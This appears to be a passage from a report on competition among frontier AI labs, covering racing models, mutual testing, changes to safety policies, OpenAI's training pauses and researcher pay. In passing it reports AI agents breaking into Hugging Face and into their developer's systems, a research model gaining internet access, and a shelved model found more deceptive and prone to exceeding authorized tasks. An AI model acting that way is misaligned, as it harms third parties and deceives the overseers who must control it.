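A race of this kind is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely: the companies trust each other to cooperate, both gain a lot if they do, a company loses little if it cooperates alone, a company gains little if it exploits the other's cooperation, and both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

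An example with invented payoffs shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a lab gets 3 if both labs cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 4 if it exploits the other and 1 if neither cooperates. Each lab then does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If customers punish exploitation, so that the 4 falls to 2, a lab does better by cooperating when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If cooperating alone also becomes less harmful, so that the 0 rises to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33%.

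Askell and colleagues wrote before labs had tested each other's models, but their conditions apply fairly directly to mutual testing. A lab must trust its partner to test fairly, use the results only for safety and offer similar access in return. The 2025 pilot probably built some of that trust, but the dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude that summer may have weakened it. Askell and colleagues warn that trust leads to more trust and distrust to more distrust, so an argument about something else can easily damage a testing arrangement.

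Some experimental evidence supports this kind of spiral. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

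People often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and they also tended to choose it more when they fell behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only in exploratory analysis, after the data supported neither of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Each player also risked a setback only for themselves, whereas a lab's mistake could hurt everyone.

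When rival labs test each other's models, both can gain because each may find faults that the other has missed. This gain was modest in 2025, when OpenAI said it already knew of most of the problems that Anthropic found. It would probably be larger with pre-release models, which their developers understand less well.

A lab that lets a rival test a commercial model through the API loses little if the rival gives nothing back, because the rival could usually have bought much the same access. Deeper access would make the tests more useful, but the lab's potential loss grows quickly with it.

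A lab is most tempted to exploit its partner around a launch. If each lab finds a serious fault in the other's next model and only one postpones its release, the other gains customers by releasing a faulty model on schedule. A lab can also share less than it receives, as OpenAI did in 2025 by keeping its models' reasoning text private. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies take turns opening up gradually, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step. Two labs could start with commercial models and move to unreleased ones only after several fair exchanges.

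Mutual testing does worst on how much the labs would all lose by doing nothing. A major accident could hurt every lab's reputation and bring in strict regulation, so the labs have a strong common interest in avoiding one. But labs that don't test each other's models can still test their own and bring in METR or a government institute. Neither lab loses much if the arrangement fails, so neither has much reason to take risks to keep it going.

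### The case for a race to the top

Competition can also encourage safety. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. The most likely reason is that unsafe products lose them sales, damage their reputations, and expose them to lawsuits and penalties. If AI customers and regulators rewarded safety in the same way, taking precautions would be less of a competitive disadvantage for a lab and might even become an advantage.

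These rewards are probably weaker in AI. Customers usually can't tell how safe a model is, and even its developer may not know. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for, so liability would deter the worst accidents less than it should.

Businesses that build products on a lab's model have more reason to care about its safety than most consumers do, since they often bear the cost when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which a model's provider can charge such firms more for safer models. In this market, stronger competition among the firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The result concerns competition between buyers, so it doesn't show that competition between labs has the same effect. Mutual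 testing might strengthen this market by giving buyers results from a company with no interest in hiding the model's faults.

Some safety work also makes a product better, so safety doesn't always require the sacrifice that Armstrong and colleagues assumed. A model that keeps a developer's password secret, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. Other precautions do make a model less useful, as when Claude avoided inventing facts by declining to answer many of OpenAI's test questions.

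Supporters of a "race to the top" make the stronger claim that a leading lab can raise its rivals' standards by raising its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues provide some formal support for this. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing if the firm can quietly change its plans later.

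Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about what one lab can achieve. In its model, three labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing each lab uses for research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

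These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is still useful for comparing the contest with other motives. Gan calculates how much an extra month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepts it. The threshold is 0.25% under the common rule but 8.3% for a racing lab. The hope of winning the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, while each lab's disregard for the harm it does to the others adds only half a point.

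If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. In Gan's model, when one of *N* equally placed labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning. Two labs always meet this condition, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times what each lab keeps, and with four more than eight times. A race to the top therefore looks much more plausible between two labs than among the larger group that now competes.

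In Gan's model, labs also respond to any safety improvement by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. If mutual testing made safety research more productive, it would probably still help, though less than its direct effect suggests. Gan also expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

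### Which assumptions fit today's labs

The basic conflict between speed and safety is realistic. A lab that gave outside testers more time with a new model would usually have to launch later. A fast race also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if labs replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety research.

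A single race with one winner fits AI development less well, because labs keep releasing new systems and customers can switch between them. Askell and colleagues note that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research. Repeated competition also gives labs a chance to reward cooperation and punish cheating. But if one lab made a sudden leap that others couldn't match, competition would be much closer to the race Armstrong and colleagues described. The value of being first is probably the most important uncertainty in all these models of racing, and labs that expect such a leap have the strongest reason to race.

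Gan's assumption that the danger can come from any lab is more realistic than the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic. A lab can do harm without winning the race, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If Gan's assumption holds, a careless lab endangers everyone even when it is behind, so a leading lab has a reason to help weaker rivals with safety even if it gets little in return.

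Labs know a lot about their rivals' released models and much less about their unreleased ones. This is closer to the hidden-progress version of Fudenberg and Koh's model than to either of Armstrong's extremes, full knowledge or none. That is a reason to think revealing internal progress could help today's labs, if they can slow down in response and don't just use the information to race harder.

The assumption that matters most for mutual testing is that companies know how risky their own technology is. Armstrong's teams choose an exact safety level, and the firms in Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's models know how the danger changes with their speed, so they could learn nothing new about their own safety from a rival's test. Real labs often don't know how their AI systems will behave, and finding out is the main purpose of testing. The racing models can explain why a lab might ignore a warning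 or refuse to share an AI system, but they leave out the main benefit that mutual testing could bring.

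## Commercial pressure and labs' safety commitments

If the racing models are right, a lab will cut precautions when delay is expensive and a rival is close behind. Labs' actions since 2025 only partly fit this prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their safety policies to take rivals' behavior into account, in ways that let them do less than they once promised. But in 2026, when competition was stronger than ever, OpenAI twice stopped training its best models and held back one it had planned to release.

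### The money at stake

Frontier labs commit huge sums to computing before they know what they will earn from it. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors cover the difference. In *OpenAI files for IPO*, Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 and faced pressure to show it could earn enough to justify its valuation.

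Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering (IPO). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company's revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost a little over half of its revenue, compared with twice its revenue a year earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
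|---|---|---|
| Latest private valuation | $852 billion (March 2026) | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| Revenue | $13 billion in 2025 | $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Spending | $34 billion in total in 2025 | $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 |
| Share offering | Filed confidentially in June 2026, then put off its listing to 2027 | Filed publicly in October 2026, aiming to list in mid-November and raise up to $100 billion |

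Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing power than it uses now. Its contracts with seven named suppliers total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). That is nearly 14 years of revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate, so the contracts make sense only if sales keep growing very quickly.

Customers can also move between labs within months. OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's in 2025, but by early March 2026 the two were close, at annual rates of about $25 billion and $19 billion (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). A lab that delays a model by a few months could therefore lose a lot of business.

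These figures show only a motive for cutting corners. They also provide some evidence that the pressure has eased, because Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and could afford a delay more easily than it could a year earlier. It is unclear whether its new shareholders would accept one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is the clearest case of a lab loosening a promise with competitors in mind. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

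Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

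An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but will not necessarily delay.

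The appendix contains no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, the situation in which the racing models predict the most danger.

The promise to match careful rivals is also weak in practice, because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of its competitors' protections. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which case it is in. Mutual testing could provide some of that evidence, so better cooperation between labs would make the promise harder to escape.

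Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some protections at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from governments.

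In other statements, the company gave competition more prominence. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

It is fair to say that competition weakened a promise, but there is much less evidence that it weakened the precautions actually in place. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, "has not yet arisen". It kept the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025. The new version also added duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports.

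Critics care more about how the change affected the value of such promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's commitments. The policy has also been easy to change since then, and Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Anthropic's board has to approve each revision, but no one outside the company does, which a rival would have to consider when deciding whether to slow down in return.

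OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks, has a different kind of escape clause. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that once people can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm.

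This is sensible for a single decision, but it could work badly if several labs adopted it. Each lab could set its standards slightly above those of its least careful competitor, and the whole industry's standards would then fall whenever that competitor's did. The duty to announce any change is a useful check because outsiders would at least know that standards were falling. The clause may not last in this form, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

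Rivalry had earlier helped to spread such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and Anthropic counts this as a success for its "race to the top". The timing supports the claim, although the other labs may already have had similar plans.

### Less time for testing

Reports of rushed testing are more direct evidence that safety commitments have eroded, because they describe what labs did. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test its o3 model before the planned launch, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

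Both explanations may be true. Automated tests can run thousands of prompts overnight, and a company that releases small updates often has less to test each time. But some tests cannot be shortened this way. Anthropic found that laboratory trials of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Efficiency also hardly explains why OpenAI gave SecureBio less time with Astra than it had agreed to.

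Goldman recalls that Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, also wrote that at the company "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was in a position to know, but he left for Anthropic in mid-2024, and his remark is about an earlier period than the one in which OpenAI halted its training.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

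In July 2026, Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among leading AI developers that they might soon need to slow down but that no lab could risk doing so alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down on its own.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI acted after its agents broke into Hugging Face and after early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

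OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration.

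A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This one covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

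Between the two announcements, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), cited the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

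The pauses have other possible explanations besides a willingness to put safety before sales. OpenAI was short of computing power by September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Halting a training run can free chips for paying customers. The company also had to protect itself, because its agents had broken into some of its systems and it could hardly continue research on computers that its models might tamper with.

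The shelved model is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests, before any customer had used the model and without a public accident involving it. The commercial cost is still uncertain. Businesses don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving the model may have cost OpenAI a month or two of sales from a product that could have damaged its reputation.

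Anthropic also showed some restraint. Earlier in 2026, it limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity threat the model posed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

All this makes it hard to argue that competition prevents a lab from slowing down alone. But labs may slow down only briefly, or only when their own systems have frightened them. OpenAI's longest known delay was to its largest training run, and it came after an accident that would have been hard to ignore.

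### The call to "pace the frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff at several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

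Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that labs should slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time well.

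Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but not to slowing down alone. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. In the essay, as in the February policy, Anthropic's most burdensome promises depend on what others do.

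The other leaders agreed quickly, but to different things:

- Sam Altman said that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators. A day later he added that labs need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, which Amodei had sought, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.
- Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He connected the essay to his own plan for a standards body, as Sharma (2026) noted in *From AI race to AI brakes*.
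- Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Musk's qualification is significant because a lab that delays a model's release but keeps improving it in private has not slowed the race. In some theoretical models of racing, hidden progress also makes cooperation harder. Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff shortly before the essay appeared, but by early December no group of labs had announced one.

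The agreement that followed was modest. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argued that a leading lab could counteract it by setting an example. He admitted that staying in the lead also accelerates the field.

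Mowshowitz used that admission to argue, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a lab that races to set an example also gives others a reason to race. He thought the example didn't justify this if it still fell well short of what safety requires. The disagreement depends largely on how safe the best current practice is, which neither essay can settle.

### Caution, cooperation and personal hostility

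How careful each lab is, how much labs cooperate, and how well their leaders get along are separate questions, though people who blame competition for weak safety work often conflate them. For example, OpenAI was careful without cooperating when it halted its own training, and OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025 while competing with each other.

The evidence that competition reduces labs' caution is stronger for their promises than for their conduct. Anthropic named competition as a reason for changing its policy, but outsiders have to infer why a particular test was short. No one can observe how long the lab would have tested that model without a rival.

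The events of 2026 suggest that more competition between labs doesn't always mean less cooperation. OpenAI had been in safety talks with Anthropic and Google since July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. During those months, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares and competing for the same business customers. In September, OpenAI promised to develop standards with other labs "with or without government support".

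Competition may instead determine which kinds of cooperation go ahead. Labs have moved faster on neutral evaluators and common standards, which reveal little to competitors, than on deeper mutual testing. But legal risk and fear of leaks could explain the same pattern. The growth in talks may also reflect self-interest rather than goodwill, since companies that expect rules have good reason to help write them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fear of cyberattacks had pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice that summer.

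Amodei and Altman, at least, are personally hostile to each other. In late February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had failed to reach, Amodei wrote a memo to staff calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and some of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign dishonest, and at a summit the two declined to hold hands for a group photograph. Goldman, who recounts these incidents, asks how much cooperation on safety anyone can expect from them.

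In June Amodei told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he had left OpenAI because of distrust and dishonesty, and stressed that cooperation needs trustworthy partners, according to a summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Such distrust is a plausible obstacle to mutual testing. The memo also came at about the time the companies' lawyers were working on their testing agreement, though no source connects the two. The quarrel was partly about a contract both companies wanted, so it is hard to separate dislike from competition.

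Later events suggest that hostility matters less than the photograph implied. Altman endorsed Amodei's plan for evaluators on the day it appeared, about six months after the memo. Musk included OpenAI in his proposal for mutual testing, although he had sued the company and lost. He had also been a vocal critic of Anthropic, but by October his company SpaceXAI was one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power.

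## Researcher pay and movement between labs

Frontier labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and since 2025 they have offered a few researchers packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Writers on cooperation between labs often treat this competition as an obstacle. Felstead cites one of the packages as a sign of the competition that could weaken safety work. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba asked in an interview with Zeff how the industry could set a standard for collaboration despite the "war for talent". Neither explains how high pay would stop two labs from testing each other's models.

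Safety collaboration between rival labs may be hard partly because researchers carry valuable knowledge in their heads. The more valuable that knowledge becomes, the more a lab loses when someone leaves, so it may tell its own staff less and keep them away from competitors who might hire them. Its safety team may also lose people to better offers. There is good evidence that knowledge moves with people and that companies fight over it, but much less evidence that this has prevented any joint safety work.

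### What the labs pay

In the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, the press reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman said Meta was making such offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed them, adding that they were cheap compared with the value the researchers create. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to 宁明亮Seerning's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026).

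Wired then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, and Stone called that report false too. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's technology chief told employees that only a few leadership roles commanded a premium. So Meta very probably made some enormous offers, but outsiders don't know how many people accepted them or on what terms.

The best-documented case is Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models. Bloomberg reported that Meta offered Pang more than $200 million over several years. According to TipRanks, packages like this consisted mainly of Meta shares, along with a salary and a signing bonus. Much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service. *Ruoming Pang, Meta's $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (Observer, 2026) reported that Pang left for OpenAI after seven months. Pang therefore probably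 never received most of the money.

Ordinary salaries are far lower. The figures below come from American visa filings cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* and from a comparison by Fortune (2025). The filings predate Meta's hiring spree, and none of the figures includes shares or bonuses.

| Company | Staff | Base salary in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 technical employees | $200,000 to $530,000 |
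| Anthropic | 14 employees | $300,000 to $690,000 |
| Thinking Machines | 4 technical employees | $450,000 to $500,000 |
| Meta | Research engineers | Up to $440,000 |

Shares make up most of the difference between these salaries and the totals in the headlines. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarized in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*.

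By late 2026, rising share prices had made ordinary staff rich too. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have, on average, about $66 million of stock after working long enough to own it.

Estimates of how many Anthropic employees became millionaires differ widely. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites one firm, Hill, which put about 5,100 of the company's 5,300 employees above $1 million. Another firm, Sacra, put the number at 2,800, including former employees, but it counted only vested shares and assumed a lower valuation.

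Unvested shares give staff a strong reason to stay. Most of Anthropic's newer share awards vest over four years, and the company had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense from them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. This incentive may weaken as staff sell their shares. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

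### How often researchers change labs

High pay hasn't kept researchers at Meta. In one year the company hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to data that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Ethan Knight spent only a few weeks at Meta's new lab before joining OpenAI. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz left Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI early in 2026, then moved to Meta by August. Two weeks later, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported another prominent departure, which Tulloch had put off until Meta launched its Muse models.

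In the same data, the median researcher at Anthropic has been with the company for only 0.8 years. Anthropic grew from 940 employees to about 5,300 in less than two years, so most of its staff would be new even if no one had ever left. The short median tenure is therefore compatible with Benson's remark about low attrition.

### What a departing researcher knows

Researchers often call the knowledge a lab wants to protect its "recipe": how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, which techniques work and which have already failed. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about Chinese labs, reports that a full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing. Rivals pay so much for the recipe, it explains, because a new hire who knows what to avoid can save more than their salary. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024 and soon made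 progress on the kind of model Zhou had worked on at Alibaba. The article adds that technical details leak most often in job interviews, because some candidates describe their current team's methods.

These accounts rely partly on recruiters and unnamed insiders, but they show why a lab might restrict information internally. There is little direct evidence that labs have done so because of recruiting. Observer describes TBD Lab, a unit in Meta's new lab, as smaller and more secretive than the rest, though Meta could have many reasons for that. At Anthropic in 2024, by contrast, a visiting fellow was awed by how much staff posted about their work on internal message channels, but the company then had only hundreds of employees and much less to lose.

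Lawsuits are stronger evidence that companies fear losing knowledge when staff leave. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, companies filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, and cases about AI rose sharply.

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported.

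xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version permanently in June. Even if Li had revealed secrets, xAI had described only passive receipt by OpenAI, which isn't enough for liability. Lin also considered it routine for employers to ask candidates about their past work, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked for it, and in July it asked the court to make xAI pay about $1 million of its legal fees. xAI has also sued Li, who denies wrongdoing. In February the law firm Beck Reed Riden described a criminal investigation of Li by the FBI.

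Apple has had more success with a hardware-related suit it filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Apple alleges that a former engineer used a software bug to download Apple files while working for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring parts of unreleased products to interviews. OpenAI denies the allegations. In October, a judge said he was highly likely to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, according to *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* (The Straits Times). Apple's latest complaint alleges that 481 trade secrets were stolen (Clough, 2026, *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*).

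Apple and OpenAI had been partners for two years, with ChatGPT built into Apple's software. Even so, hundreds of Apple employees moved to OpenAI, and the dispute between the companies went to court.

Both cases suggest that trade-secret law protects a company's files much better than it protects what a researcher remembers. A lab that wants to keep a technique secret therefore has good reason to limit how many people learn it. This is probably the best argument that competition for researchers makes labs more closed. But it is an inference from the law, and the suits don't show what labs tell their staff.

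### Why California labs can't hold on to their staff

In many places, a company can protect its know-how with a non-compete clause, which bars departing employees from joining a rival for a set period. California voids these clauses, and a law that took effect in 2024 required employers to notify their staff of this. California courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor can't avoid using the old employer's secrets. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, a California court reasoned that accepting the doctrine would in effect turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes.

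Free movement between employers may have helped Silicon Valley's companies as a group. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares them with the technology firms along Route 128 near Boston, which were more self-contained and secretive. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often and exchanged ideas with friends at other firms. Saxenian argued that this openness helped Silicon Valley adapt better than Route 128 when both ran into trouble in the 1980s.

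The law professor Ronald Gilson offered a legal explanation in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't. Firms want to hire their rivals' engineers and keep their own, so where non-competes are enforceable, they will probably all use them, even if they would all gain from a more open market. California solved this collective action problem by refusing to enforce them. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law.

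Safety methods and norms probably spread between AI labs in the same way. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike later made the same move. Researchers who have worked at both companies know how each approaches risk and whom to call with a problem. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement also suggests that many staff at different labs share concerns that don't depend on their employer.

Movement between labs can't replace mutual testing, however. A new hire can explain in general terms how to build good safety evaluations, but can't reveal the faults of a former employer's unreleased model without breaking a duty of confidence. Researchers who change labs also spread methods for making models more capable, which helps lagging labs catch up. In some theoretical models of an AI race, close competitors take more risks than distant ones, so free movement could improve labs' safety methods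 while making the race more dangerous.

Google DeepMind can slow this movement because it is based in London, and English courts enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some British staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, and kept paying them during that time. After a year, the newest model a researcher worked on may no longer be at the frontier.

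### Why labs can't agree to stop recruiting each other's staff

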